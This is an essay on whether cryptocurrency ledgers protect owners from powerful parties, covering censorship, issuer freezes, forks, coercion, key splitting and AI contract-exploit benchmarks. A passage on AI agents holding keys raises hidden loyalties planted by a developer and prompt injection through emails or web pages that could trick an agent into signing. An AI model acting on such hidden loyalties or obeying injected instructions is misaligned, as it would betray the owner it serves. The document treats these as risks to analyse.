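Bitcoin mining tends to concentrate, so a few people may control a majority of the computing power. About 15 million machines were mining bitcoin in 2025, according to Rosenthal, and only about one in 200 would win a block during its useful life of around 18 months. Their owners therefore join pools that share the rewards, and the pool's operator usually chooses which transactions go into its blocks. Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, predicted in 2008 that mining would pass to specialists with "server farms". In June 2014 a single pool, GHash, reached 51% of the computing power.

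In 2025 two pools, Foundry USA and AntPool, found roughly half of Bitcoin's blocks. That year the Lido service managed about a quarter of Ethereum's deposits, though it divided them among many operators. Pools are less powerful than these figures suggest, because miners can switch to another pool in minutes, and many left GHash in 2014. But pools may be less independent of one another than they look. Rosenthal cites research on the pools that together had 86% of Bitcoin's computing power in March 2021, which found that all but one had known links to Bitmain. An attacker can also pay miners to switch. In August 2025 the company Qubic tried to gain a majority on Monero, a smaller ledger, by offering extra rewards to miners who joined its pool.

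In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts that mixes people's coins to hide where they came from. Most Ethereum validators take ready-made blocks from specialists instead of assembling their own, and several of the intermediaries in that trade began to leave out sanctioned transactions. Anton Wahrstätter and colleagues found in 2023 that actors who complied with the sanctions had produced 46% of blocks, and that the affected transactions took 85% longer to enter the ledger, around 29 seconds instead of 16. This matches the arithmetic for Bitcoin's miners, since a transaction that only 54% of blocks will accept should wait 1 / 0.54, or about 1.85, times as long on average.

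Censorship by nearly half of the network therefore delayed Tornado Cash's users by 13 seconds. Excluding them completely would have required a majority willing to reject other people's blocks that contained their transactions, and nobody organised one. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, after an appeals court ruled that it had exceeded its powers. An automated court that answered to the Treasury might have ruled differently.

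Validators on Sui, a smaller network, organised to overrule its ledger. In May 2025, thieves took around $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on Sui. The validators, who numbered only a little over a hundred, agreed to ignore every transaction from the thieves' addresses, which froze about $160 million. Validators and depositors with about 90% of the deposits then voted to change the software so that it could move the money without the thieves' signatures.

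Validators depend on their suppliers, who can stop or slow a ledger but can't forge anyone's signature. In 2017 researchers discovered that Bitmain's mining machines contained code that would have let the company shut them down remotely. Bitmain said it had meant the feature for owners whose machines went missing. Governments can cut off miners' electricity. When China did so as part of its 2021 mining ban, Bitcoin's total computing power fell by about half within two months. It recovered by the end of the year because miners shipped their machines to places such as Texas and Kazakhstan. Internet providers could also disrupt a ledger. The security firm Trail of Bits reported in 2022 that three of them carried 60% of Bitcoin's traffic. The recovery after China's ban is encouraging for Alice, as long as some country outside the stronger party's reach will accept the machines.

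### Assets with an issuer

A stablecoin is a token whose issuer promises to redeem it, usually for a dollar. The token is a smart contract, and the two largest issuers, Tether and Circle, have built a blocklist into theirs. Before moving any tokens, the contract checks the sender's address against the list. If the issuer has added Alice's address, she can't move her tokens even with a valid signature. Tether can also effectively confiscate blocked tokens by destroying them and issuing new ones to somebody else.

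The biggest use of these powers so far followed a theft from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, on 29 October 2026. TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance in the Largest Hack* (2026) attributes the theft to a North Korean group. The signatures seem to have been genuine, so under the ledgers' rules the thieves became the holders. *Binance hit by record $6.3 billion crypto hack, scrambles to freeze funds* (Martin, 2026) reports that Binance found no evidence that a private key had leaked and suspected that the attacker had used an engineer's laptop to submit withdrawals.

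Tether froze 971 million of its tokens 37 minutes after the main transfers, and Circle froze 823 million three minutes later, according to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026). Ripple froze its own dollar token but could not freeze $296 million in XRP, a coin closely associated with the company, because XRP has no blocklist. The thieves kept about $2.4 billion in bitcoin and ether, Ethereum's coin. Novaknown calculates that companies stopped about 42% of the stolen money. They stopped about 3% after an earlier theft of $1.5 billion, almost all of it in ether, from the exchange Bybit.

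The thieves also exchanged about 325 million of Tether's tokens for ether at a rate more than 10% worse than the market rate. They were evidently willing to accept that loss to quickly get a coin that no issuer could freeze.

An owner who worries mainly about thieves might reasonably prefer the dollar token. But Alice is worried about somebody who could give orders to Tether and Circle, and Circle said it had acted "in coordination with law enforcement". Removing the blocklist from the contract wouldn't end the issuer's power over her tokens, because the issuer could still refuse to redeem them, and without redemption they are not worth a dollar.

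### Emergency councils

Arbitrum is a network that runs on top of Ethereum and processes transactions more cheaply. It has an elected Security Council of twelve people, and any nine of them can change its core contracts immediately. In April 2026 thieves stole about $292 million from KelpDAO, a finance project, and left some of the proceeds on Arbitrum. Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) describes what the council did on the night of 20–21 April:

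1. It altered the contract that passes messages from Ethereum to Arbitrum, adding a function that could imitate a message from any address.
2. It used the function to send an instruction that appeared to come from the thief, moving 30,766 ether to an address where the thief could not reach it.
3. It put the original contract back.

All three steps took place in one operation. The Block reported the freeze in *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026). Most people who replied to the announcement on Arbitrum's forum were pleased, but several asked what would stop the council from doing the same to somebody who wasn't a thief. One pointed out that the council could add the function again for any purpose, and another that nobody had published criteria for using it. Other users were relying on the good judgment of nine people.

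Those people then attracted a court's attention. On 1 May a lawyer for clients who had won American judgments against North Korea posted a restraining notice on the forum, as The Defiant's *Lawyer Attempts to Seize Frozen ETH Linked to Kelp Exploit* reports. The clients sought the ether as North Korean property. A week later Arbitrum's token holders voted by 90.96% to release it to a fund helping to repair the damage from the theft, but according to The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026), the court's order restricted the transfer. A judge can order people to use powers they have shown they possess, even though she can't order a signature scheme to produce a signature.

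The council acted again after the Binance theft, moving ether and Arbitrum tokens worth about $30 million out of the attacker's wallet. CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reports that a proposal to give these assets to Binance reached the required 150 million tokens of support in December 2026.

The KelpDAO thieves still had most of the stolen money, and they converted it to bitcoin through THORChain, a service that swaps coins between ledgers. TRM Labs' *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026* (2026) found no operator there who would freeze or reject the transfers. Alice could use the same route to get her ether off Arbitrum if the stronger party came after it, as long as she moved faster than the council.

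### Developers and the DAO fork

Bitcoin and Ethereum have no standing council with such powers, but their users can change the software, and developers write most of the changes. In August 2010 someone exploited a bug to create 184 billion bitcoins, although the rules allow only 21 million. Nakamoto published corrected software within hours, and miners adopted it and abandoned the ledger that included the extra coins. Hardly anyone objected, because keeping those coins would have made bitcoin worthless.

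The harder case, in 2016, involved The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum. Investors had put in about 12 million ether, worth around $150 million. The fund's code paid out withdrawals before it updated the investor's balance. On 17 June an attacker used this flaw to withdraw the same money repeatedly, taking about 3.6 million ether, worth roughly $50 million. The fund's rules prevented the attacker from spending it for about a month.

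Ethereum's users spent the month arguing over whether to intervene. Some said that the code had done exactly what it was written to do, and that a ledger whose users rewrite unpopular outcomes is no better than a bank. Others thought it absurd to let a thief keep a large share of all ether because of a programming mistake. In a hasty poll weighted by holdings, 87% favoured intervention, but the voters held only about 5% of all ether. Developers released software that transferred The DAO's ether, including the attacker's share, to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. Most miners adopted the change on 20 July.

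A minority kept the old rules. Their ledger, Ethereum Classic, still exists, and on it the attacker kept the coins. Anyone who had owned ordinary ether before the fork now owned the same amount on both ledgers. Bechtold and colleagues treat such forks as an exception to the idea that ledgers are tamper-proof, because they leave two incompatible records and the outside world has to choose between them. In this case most exchanges and businesses chose the ledger on which the attacker had lost the coins.

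The developers could not have done this alone. They needed miners, exchanges and many users to run the new software voluntarily. Later attempts have been less successful. In 2017 a coding accident locked up more than 500,000 ether belonging to users of a wallet called Parity, and a proposal to release it was voted down the following year, even though it would not have taken coins from anyone. That may reassure people who hold ether, but another exception remains possible, and some Bitcoin developers have proposed freezing coins that a quantum computer could steal.

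### Checking for yourself, and leaving

Supporters of public ledgers reply that anyone who tries to overrule a ledger has to do it in the open and can't make anybody follow. Alice can run a full node, a program that downloads the entire ledger and checks every signature and rule for itself. Bitcoin's ledger is several hundred gigabytes and fits on an ordinary computer with a large disk. If miners publish a block that spends her coin without her signature, her node rejects it, and so does everyone else's. The miners have then spent a lot of money on electricity to produce coins that no honest user will accept.

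Bitcoin's users showed in 2017 that miners don't decide its rules. A group of companies, including miners with more than 80% of Bitcoin's computing power, agreed to double the size of its blocks. Many users thought larger blocks would make it too expensive to run a node and refused to install the software. The companies abandoned the plan that November.

Users who dislike a change can split off onto a separate version of the ledger, called a fork, and keep their coins there, as Ethereum Classic's users did. They can also use a fork to punish an attack. If a group of miners abused its majority, everyone else might switch to a fork on which the group's machines were useless. If the attackers were validators, the fork might delete their deposits. The threat may be enough to keep a majority honest.

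Szabo, who supports public blockchains, concedes in the Nakamoto Institute's *Money, Blockchains, and Social Scalability* that they are dreadfully inefficient as computers. He thinks the waste is worthwhile because it lets people with different laws, customs and languages use the same institution, which human institutions have usually struggled to do. Having thousands of people repeat the same check is wasteful if they all trust one bank, but Alice wants that duplication because she can't trust the bank or the government behind it.

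### When a few parties run the machines

Leaving works better when more holders leave together. If holders of 2% of bitcoin's value leave with Alice, and the coins on their fork trade at 2% of the old price, each block pays its miner about $3,500. By Budish's formula, that deters attacks worth up to about $70,000. The majority they left already owns suitable machines and could attack the fork with a small fraction of them. Ethereum Classic shows the danger, since attackers have replaced stretches of its history lasting, by Budish's account, from half an hour to a day. The fork could switch to a different kind of mining puzzle to make the old machines useless, but Budish quotes a warning from Ethereum's founder, Vitalik Buterin, that this works only once. After that, the attacker can return with machines that suit any puzzle.

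Token issuers also influence which fork survives. Tether holds one dollar for each token, so after a split it can redeem the tokens on only one of the two ledgers. Loans and exchanges that depend on those tokens would stop working properly on the other ledger. Alice might therefore be free to move to a new fork but lose most of what made the original ledger useful.

If AI systems run most of the validators, even a large number of validators may make few independent decisions. Malkhi and Reiter's point about servers with identical software applies here. Ten thousand validators that follow the same AI model, or rent space from the same three cloud companies, could all start refusing Alice's transactions on the same afternoon. The human users who rebelled in 2017 read forums, argued and changed their minds about what to install. AI agents could do this too, perhaps faster, but if they answer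 to the stronger party, they have no reason to take Alice's side.

Her own node can still alert her to a problem if it receives the real blocks. A party that controls her internet connection could feed it a false version of the ledger. With a tenth of Bitcoin's computing power, that party could produce a block about every 100 minutes instead of every ten. Bitcoin makes its puzzle easier only after 2,016 blocks, which would take 140 days at that speed, so an alert owner would have plenty of time to notice the delay. A second connection, such as a satellite receiver, would reveal the false ledger sooner.

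Most owners don't run a node. Their wallet app looks up what they own on a company's server. In March 2022 Infura, which supplied this data to the popular wallet MetaMask, accidentally blocked users in Venezuela while changing its settings to comply with new sanctions. The users still had their coins and could have switched to another supplier, but many probably saw only an error message.

AI could make independent checking easier. Hardly any owners can read Bitcoin's source code, but an AI assistant could read it, run the node, compare several connections and warn Alice in plain language. The assistant would need to run on her own computer, because one on the stronger party's servers could falsely tell her everything was fine. She would also need a computer that runs the programs she chooses. If every machine on sale runs only software that a few firms have approved, those firms decide what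 she sees of the ledger, and the same machine probably holds her private key.

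## What happens when an owner is coerced, deceived or loses the key?

Nobody has a practical way to forge Alice's signature, so a thief who wants her bitcoin has to get the key from her or make her sign. As cryptography improves, attackers have more reason to target her instead. Security engineers call it a wrench attack when the thief uses or threatens violence. A signature Alice makes under threat looks the same as one she makes freely, so miners will process it. A bank might have delayed an unusual payment long enough for somebody to ask questions.

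### Kidnappings and home invasions

*Intel3D H1 2026 Wrench Attacks* (2026), by the blockchain security company CertiK, lists 52 verified attacks worldwide in the first half of 2026, up from 39 a year earlier. Sixteen were kidnappings and 20 were home invasions, up from one home invasion in the first half of 2025. In March, attackers broke into a couple's home near Paris and used violence to make them transfer about €900,000 in bitcoin. CertiK's *2025 Skynet Wrench Attacks Report* counts 72 attacks in all of 2025, 75% more than in 2024.

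CertiK includes a case only if it is public and supported by evidence such as a police statement, a court document or reputable news coverage. Many victims keep quiet because they fear retaliation or the tax authorities, and police may record an attack as an ordinary robbery. In France, CertiK found 33 cases, up from 10, while the interior minister reported 77, up from 45. The minister's definition may be broader, but CertiK seems to have counted about a fifth of the official total in 2025 and over two-fifths in 2026, so some of the increase in its French count probably reflects better reporting. Outside France, its count fell from 29 to 19.

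The financial figures are even less reliable. CertiK records $124.1 million for the half-year, but that includes ransoms nobody paid and money victims got back. *Violent Physical Crypto Thefts Surge to $30m in Losses* (Muncaster, 2026) reports an estimate by the research company Chainalysis of $30 million in losses for 2026 up to early August.

Millions of people hold cryptocurrency, so the risk to any one of them is still small, but it isn't confined to the rich or the careless. Marilyne Ordekian, who studies these attacks, told Insurance Journal (2025) that many victims weren't millionaires. *Investigating Wrench Attacks* (Ordekian and colleagues, 2024) found that the victims included people with advanced security experience, drawing on 146 news articles, online forums and ten interviews with victims and experts.

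Attackers often start from leaked data. CertiK describes criminals combining customer databases, tax records and public ledger activity into a file on each target, with an address and estimated wealth. French authorities allege that a tax administration employee sold information about cryptocurrency investors to criminals. *Anatomy of a High-Profile Data Breach (2023)*, a survey of people affected by a leak of wallet customers' details, found two who reported physical threats and 30 who were moderately to extremely worried about their safety. A government already has the tax records, so it wouldn't have to buy such files.

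### Court orders and the Prince Group bitcoin

Governments can also compel owners lawfully. A judge can order Alice to hand over her coins and, if she refuses, fine or jail her for contempt of court. If her money were in a bank, the judge could order the bank to pay, but with bitcoin she can accept the punishment and keep the coins. In 2021 prosecutors in the Bavarian town of Kempten said that a man who had served more than two years for fraud had never given them the password to a wallet holding over 1,700 bitcoin.

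Forfeiture is a claim against the property itself, on the grounds that it came from a crime or was used in one. In October 2025 the US government filed such a claim against about 127,271 bitcoin, then worth around $15 billion. According to the Justice Department's *Verified Complaint in Rem* (2025), the coins were the proceeds of online fraud and money laundering directed by Chen Zhi, chairman of the Cambodian conglomerate Prince Group. Chen denies the charges. According to the complaint, he personally kept the seed phrases, lists of words from which a wallet program can rebuild its private keys. He apparently didn't rely on an exchange that could have handed the coins over.

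The public does not know how the government got the coins. The complaint states only that they later moved to other addresses and are now in US custody. Bloomberg Government's *US’s Mysterious $15 Billion Crypto Haul Faces Questions in Court* (2026) traces them to December 2020, when somebody took them, apparently by hacking LuBian, a mining business that prosecutors link to Chen. They then sat almost untouched until mid-2024. One theory is that a hacker later gave them to the US. Another is that LuBian's software generated weak keys. A sound key is one of about 10⁷⁷ possibilities, but if a faulty program chooses among only four billion, an ordinary computer can try them all. A Chinese state cybersecurity agency has accused the US of carrying out the 2020 hack. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs told Bloomberg it was unclear "whether it was a hack, an internal theft, or a government operation".

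In March 2026, Chen's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the case and make the government explain how it had seized the coins. Prosecutors replied that he had no standing to ask. ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, reports that the Justice Department has also quickly rejected many claims from people who say they lost money to the scams.

Whichever theory is right, the government controlled the coins before any court decided who owned them. The judge can still order the government to return them, and it would probably obey. Alice couldn't count on that if the court answered to whoever had taken her coins.

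A government that seizes coins also has to guard them from its own staff. *The UK Government Holds 61,245 Seized Bitcoin* (Daodu, 2026) reports that a former British law enforcement officer went to prison for stealing 50 seized coins.

### Splitting the key

A threshold scheme divides authority so that a set number of key holders must agree. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published an elegant way of doing this in 1979. Suppose Alice's private key is 7. She picks another number at random, say 4, and draws the line

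*y* = 7 + 4*x*.

She gives three people the height of the line at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which is 11, 15 and 19. Any two of them can draw the line through their points and follow it back to *x* = 0, where its height is 7. One person alone learns nothing, because a line through a single point could start at any height. (Real systems use enormous numbers and arithmetic that wraps round like a clock.)

But to spend the coins, two holders have to rebuild the key on some computer, where malware could copy it. Alice can avoid this with a multi-signature arrangement, in which each holder has a separate key and the ledger accepts a transaction only if two of them sign it. She could also use multi-party computation, in which the holders' devices exchange messages to produce one ordinary signature without assembling the key anywhere.

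Suppose Alice keeps one key at home, her sister in Lisbon has the second and a custody company in Singapore has the third. To pay Bob, Alice signs the transaction and sends it to her sister, who calls back to check the amount and address before adding her signature. The company's key is a reserve. A burglar who takes Alice's device gets only one key, which can't move anything on its own. An intruder who tampers with the device while she is out also gets only that key. *SoK (2023)*, a survey of wallet security, calls this kind of tampering an "evil maid" attack.

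If a thief has a 5% chance of seizing each key, and the three chances are independent, the probability of getting at least two is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725, or about 0.7%.

The first term covers the three ways to seize exactly two keys, and the second covers seizing all three. Accidental loss follows the same formula. Alice is locked out only if she loses at least two keys, so a 5% chance of losing each key also gives her about a 0.7% chance of being locked out.

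Other arrangements usually reduce one risk by increasing the other:

| Arrangement | Chance of theft | Chance of being locked out |
|---|---|---|
| One key | 5% | 5% |
| One key, with copies in three places | 14.3% | 0.01% |
| Three keys, all needed | 0.01% | 14.3% |
| Three keys, any two needed | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Five keys, any three needed | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The last column matters because nobody can reissue a lost key. If Alice loses the deed to her flat, a registrar who is satisfied that she is Alice can issue another. In 2013 James Howells, a Welsh engineer, lost a hard drive that held the key to about 8,000 bitcoin. It ended up in a rubbish dump, and in January 2025 a judge dismissed his case against the council that wouldn't let him dig for it. Chainalysis estimated around 2020 that about a fifth of all existing bitcoin was lost or stranded, which would make losing a key a far greater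 danger to owners than being physically forced to hand it over.

The formula also assumes that the holders are honest. Alice's sister and the company together hold two keys, so they could empty the wallet without Alice.

### When one party can reach every holder

The improvement from 5% to 0.7% depends on the three risks being independent. Suppose instead that there is a 1% chance that one party seizes all the keys at once, plus enough separate risk to keep each key's total at 5%. The chance of theft is then about 1.5%, twice as high. If the whole 5% comes from a party that reaches either every holder or none of them, the chance of theft is 5%, the same as with a single key, and using five keys would not lower it.

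Accidental losses can be linked too. If Alice keeps two of the keys in her flat, one fire can destroy both. If all three are stored on devices from the same manufacturer, a fault in those devices could disable them all.

Having key holders in separate countries helps protect an owner from a national government, because the government needs foreign help to seize a second key. Portuguese police might refuse to raid the sister's home, and a court in Singapore might ask for evidence before giving the company any orders. But the separation no longer protects the owner if the stronger party directs automated police in all three countries, or can pressure the governments that do.

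A kidnapper who has Alice may not need to travel, because he can phone her sister and ask her to sign. In April 2026 kidnappers held a South Korean man in Malaysia for four days and demanded 10 million of Tether's dollar tokens from his family, who reportedly paid 3 million, according to CertiK. The police later recovered 2.46 million. CertiK warns that most people will abandon their security procedures if they believe that someone they love is in immediate danger. To protect the bitcoin, Alice's sister would have to refuse to sign while somebody was hurting Alice, and few people would want to own bitcoin on those terms. A company with a fixed rule against signing under threat might hold out better, but Alice might be hurt as a result.

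### Delays and decoys

Delayed withdrawals are meant for robbers who are in a hurry. On a ledger with smart contracts, Alice could put most of her coins in a "vault" that works like this:

1. Alice signs a request to withdraw, which appears on the ledger.
2. The contract waits seven days.
3. During that time her sister can cancel the request, which sends the coins to a reserve address that requires more signatures.
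4. If nobody cancels, the contract pays out.

An intruder can force Alice to take the first step, but would then have to hold her for a week without her sister noticing. CertiK recommends such delays, along with transaction size limits and lists of approved recipients. The delay also means Alice has to plan ahead. If her only spare credits were in the vault on 30 December, she would miss the deadline on her loan from Bob and lose her collateral.

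A government can easily hold somebody for a week, so protection against that kind of opponent comes from whoever can cancel, and only if the government can't reach that person or can't identify them.

A decoy wallet is meant to deceive an attacker about how much the owner has. Some hardware wallets, small devices that store keys and sign transactions, open a different set of accounts if the user enters a different passphrase. Alice can put a modest sum in one set, reveal that passphrase when somebody threatens her and hope that he leaves. This could work against a burglar who is guessing how much she has. But an attacker who has her tax return or an exchange's customer records can compare them with what she shows him, and AI systems should be good at linking such records to addresses on a public ledger. Decoys also create a problem for owners who have nothing hidden, because they can't prove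 it to an attacker who knows about hidden wallets.

### Owners who cannot comply

Some defenders of threshold custody argue that an owner who can't move her coins alone is safe, because threatening her is pointless. This assumes that the attacker believes she can't move them alone and wants only the coins.

Suppose an attacker hopes to get a sum *V*, thinks there is a probability *b* that hurting Alice will produce it, and expects the attack to cost *c*, including the risk of prison. Attacking pays if

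*b* × *V* > *c*.

If *V* is €1 million and *c* is €20,000, an attack is profitable whenever *b* is above 2%. To deter it, Alice would have to make the attacker more than 98% sure that neither she nor anybody who cares about her could pay. CertiK similarly says that the gangs' organisers can afford failures because they hire young men for a fixed fee. Automated police would lower *c* further and wouldn't face prison.

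The attacker may also hurt the owner to influence someone else. David Balland, a co-founder of the hardware wallet company Ledger, was kidnapped in France in January 2025. Cyber Security News reports that the attackers demanded €10 million and allegedly injured him to put pressure on the people who might pay.

Courts can also disbelieve people who say they are unable to comply. H. Beatty Chadwick, an American lawyer, spent 14 years in jail for contempt because he didn't hand over $2.5 million during his divorce. He claimed he had lost the money in bad investments abroad. A judge released him in 2009 after deciding that more time in jail wouldn't make him comply. Under British law, refusing to disclose a key after a formal notice is a crime, but if the accused produces some evidence of not having it, the prosecution has to prove otherwise. A government that wanted to stop people from using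 threshold schemes could remove that protection and punish anyone who had made themselves unable to hand over a key.

Being unable to comply still protects the coins. If the other holders are out of reach and refuse to give in, the attacker gets nothing, and Alice's family might recover the money later. Widespread use of such schemes would also make robbing cryptocurrency owners less attractive. Better lie detection could help Alice, since an attacker who could verify that she really can't comply would have less reason to continue, but it would also make decoy wallets useless.

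### Fraud and persuasion

Deceiving an owner is often easier than threatening her. The complaint against Chen describes a common method. A fraudster contacts a stranger, perhaps pretending to have the wrong number, and spends weeks or months winning the person's trust. The fraudster then suggests an investment, shows the victim invented profits on a fake website, and disappears with the money. Because the victim signs every transfer willingly, neither the ledger nor a hardware wallet detects the fraud.

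This work currently takes many people. The complaint cites an estimate that scam operations in Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar use more than 350,000 workers, many of them trafficked, and might take in $50–75 billion a year. That comes to roughly $140,000–$210,000 per worker. An AI system could hold the same conversations in any language for very little money, after studying each victim's leaked records. Targets who are too poor or too suspicious to be worth a human fraudster's time could then become profitable.

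A fraudster can also defeat a threshold scheme without Alice's key. Her sister checks payments by phone, so someone who can imitate Alice's voice could try to get one signature from the sister and another from the company. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent about $25 million to fraudsters after a video call on which the other participants, including the chief financial officer, were fakes. A question agreed in person that only Alice can answer would help, as would a delay that gives her time to see the request on the ledger.

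The Binance theft shows how patient attackers can be with a well-defended target. *Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) summarises the company's own account. In June an engineer downloaded malware while trying to install a popular AI coding tool. Binance found it and replaced the machine, but by then the attackers had learned about the engineer's colleagues. In September they contacted a software engineer about a fake job and, at the second interview, told the engineer to download an assignment containing malicious code. From that laptop they reached two more machines, then the wallet tools, and finally an internal service that signs transactions. Binance also mentions "compromised internal AI tooling" among the techniques. It had stopped 57 other North Korean attempts that year, but safeguards that depend on the same few laptops can fail together.

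Outside help recovered part of the money. The Justice Department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion* (2026) announces a forfeiture claim for $1.1 billion of it, and says the US had helped to freeze, seize or return over $2.9 billion by 23 November. Smaller victims can't assume they will be treated as well. ICIJ reports that in a separate forfeiture case, the Justice Department argued that people who had sent their money to scammers didn't deserve it back, because "those transfers were made voluntarily nonetheless". An owner who has been deceived into signing therefore needs somebody who has the power to reverse the result and will take her side.

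### AI agents that hold keys

Alice could hand the whole problem to an AI agent that acts on her behalf. It could compare each request with her habits, recognise a fake investment site and refuse to sign if it detected threats. Attackers couldn't physically hurt it. It could also answer at any hour and would be far harder to tire or embarrass than her sister.

She would then need the agent to be loyal. Its developer might have trained it to put somebody else's instructions first, either openly or through the hidden loyalties that Forethought worries about. A later update could change its behaviour. If it runs on a cloud company's servers, the company may be able to copy its memory, including the key, and a government can order the company to do so. An outsider might also trick the agent into signing by hiding instructions in an email or web page that it reads.

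Spending limits on the ledger can reduce some of these losses. The contract might let the agent spend up to 1% of Alice's coins a day, and only to addresses she has approved. Larger payments would also need her signature. If the agent turned against her and she noticed after three days, she would lose about 3% at most. The limits don't help if the agent also controls the phone or computer she uses to check her balance, since it could hide the payments.

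An agent that refuses orders given under duress raises a harder problem. If Alice can override the agent, an attacker can force her to do it. If she can't, the agent decides when she may use her own money, and a mistake could lock her out just when she needs to pay for a lawyer or a flight. The agent would then have some of the discretion of a judge, which Alice had hoped to avoid. An override that takes a week might be a sensible compromise, but it has the same weakness as the vault.

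She could instead divide the authority among three agents and require two to agree. If all three are copies of one model, the scheme is hardly safer than a single agent, because the same trick will probably fool all of them and any hidden loyalty will be in every copy. Agents from different developers, running in different countries, would make the 0.7% more realistic, provided that the developers don't all answer to the party that wants her coins.

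## Can AI break the contracts or the cryptography?

The vaults and spending limits that protect Alice's coins from kidnappers and disloyal agents are programs, and an attacker's AI can read them. It might find a mistake in the contract's code, a mistake in the software or hardware that holds her key, or a faster way to solve the mathematical problem behind her signature. A mistake in a contract endangers whatever that contract holds, and a flaw in a wallet app endangers its users. A mathematical break would endanger every owner on every ledger that uses the same kind of signature, however carefully they kept their keys.

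### Finding flaws in contracts

Smart contracts are convenient for measuring how well AI can hack. They hold money directly, their code is often public, and researchers can attack a private copy of the ledger without taking anyone's money. In December 2025 Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project with Anthropic, tested ten AI models on 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. An agent had an hour per attempt and succeeded if it ended up with more money than it started with. Together the models exploited 207 of the contracts, stealing a simulated $550.1 million.

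The models may have remembered some of those thefts from their training data. Three of the models succeeded with 19 of 34 contracts that attackers had robbed after the models' training data ended. Those 19 were worth up to $4.6 million, and two of the flaws accounted for 92% of that sum.

The researchers then ran two agents on 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. Each agent found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. One agent's run cost $3,476, so it was barely profitable. The researchers found no way to contact the developer of one contract, and four days after the agent discovered its flaw, a thief independently found the same flaw and took about $1,000.

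OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes a test built on 117 serious flaws from 40 audits. The best agent scored 71.0% at exploiting them, against 33.3% for a model released about six months earlier. Agents did worse at finding and fixing flaws. They sometimes stopped looking after finding one flaw, which can be enough for a theft, but an audit should find them all.

OpenZeppelin (2026), which audits contracts, objected that at least four of the "high severity" flaws can't be exploited, and that the models had probably seen many of the audit reports in training. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) avoided the training problem by using 22 real thefts that happened after every model's release. The best agent detected 65% of the flaws. Five agents then tried to carry out each theft, and all 110 attempts failed.

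Two months later, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported a stronger result. It tested Anthropic's models on 12 contracts with thefts reported after 1 January 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12, taking a simulated $35 million. The model had eight tries at each contract, and the contracts differed from those in the earlier test, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from a better model. The paper also reports that the simulated takings of Anthropic's recent models had been doubling every 0.7 months. That pace can't last, because in about eight months the takings would exceed all the assets in smart contracts, which OpenAI puts at over $100 billion.

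### Repairing code that nobody can change

Developers can run the same models before they launch a contract. Xiao and colleagues paid an average of $1.22 per contract. If a developer fixes everything the model finds, a thief with the same model should find little. But the contract may hold money for years, and thieves will then have models that didn't exist when the developer checked it.

Fixing flaws also seems harder than exploiting them. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects 541 real thefts that brought the thieves about $1.1 billion. When told where the flaw was, the best agent took on average 43.7% as much as the original thief, at a cost of $2.39 per case. In the repair test, the same agent stopped the theft in 45 of 94 cases, but about half of those repairs also blocked legitimate transactions, which left 22 successes. An agent using Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped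 nearly every theft, but only one of its repairs kept the contract working.

Huang and colleagues could test repairs on only 94 cases, partly because 388 of the 541 contracts had no mechanism for replacing their code. If Alice's vault has no such mechanism, no emergency council can rewrite its rules and nobody can fix a mistake in it. Anyone who can upgrade the vault can rescue her coins or take them. With an unchangeable contract, her practical defence is to withdraw her coins before a thief takes them, which takes seven days if the vault works as she intended.

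She may not get a warning. *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* (2026) says that developers are often pseudonymous and have no channel for reports, and that people still have to check what an AI auditor finds. Thieves can skip that check by trying the attack and seeing if money arrives. The paper also mentions signs, reported by the security firm Halborn, that somebody used an AI assistant in the theft of more than $120 million from the exchange Balancer in 2025.

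A machine-checked proof gives a stronger guarantee than an audit because it stays valid however intelligent the attacker is. The developer writes down exactly what the contract must never do, and a person or an AI writes a proof that the code can't do it under any sequence of transactions. A small, well-tested program then checks every step of the proof. For Alice's loan from Bob, the proof might show that the contract can release her coin only to Alice after she has paid 105 credits, or to Bob after 31 December. In 2020 the company Runtime Verification used this method to verify the contract that collects Ethereum validators' deposits. That contract was a good candidate because it is short, holds an enormous sum and can't be changed.

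Such proofs used to take specialists months. AI should greatly reduce that work, and Alice doesn't have to trust the AI that wrote the proof as long as she trusts the checker. She still has to trust that the proven statement covers everything she needs. The statement above guarantees that her coin can't leave the contract in the wrong way, but it would also be true of a contract that never released the coin at all. An accident of that kind locked up the Parity users' ether in 2017. The proof also assumes that the ledger runs the code correctly and that nobody can forge a signature.

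### The software that holds the keys

Alice's wallet runs on a phone or computer with millions of lines of other people's code. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview earlier found flaws in several major cryptographic libraries, the shared code that programs use for signing and encryption. The mathematics was sound, but programmers had implemented it incorrectly. The mining business LuBian may have lost 127,271 bitcoin to this kind of error.

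Cheng and colleagues also tested attacks on V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. Given 41 flaws that Google had already fixed, Mythos Preview took full control of the engine's process in 21 cases. None of the other models did this with the standard tools. On a set of 898 old flaws in widely used software, with some defences switched off, Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times within a two-hour limit, and an Anthropic model from a few months earlier succeeded 15 times. Many people keep their keys in a browser extension, so these results matter more to them than the strength of elliptic curves.

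This software has an advantage over contracts because its makers can update it. The models in these tests attacked flaws that a careful user would already have patched. A hardware wallet also helps because it runs far less code and can stay offline, though someone holding the device can attack the chip itself. But the owner relies on the manufacturer to write honest updates. A company that answers to the stronger party could send Alice an update that copies her key, and her wallet would install it because the update carries the company's valid signature.

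### What makes a signature hard to forge

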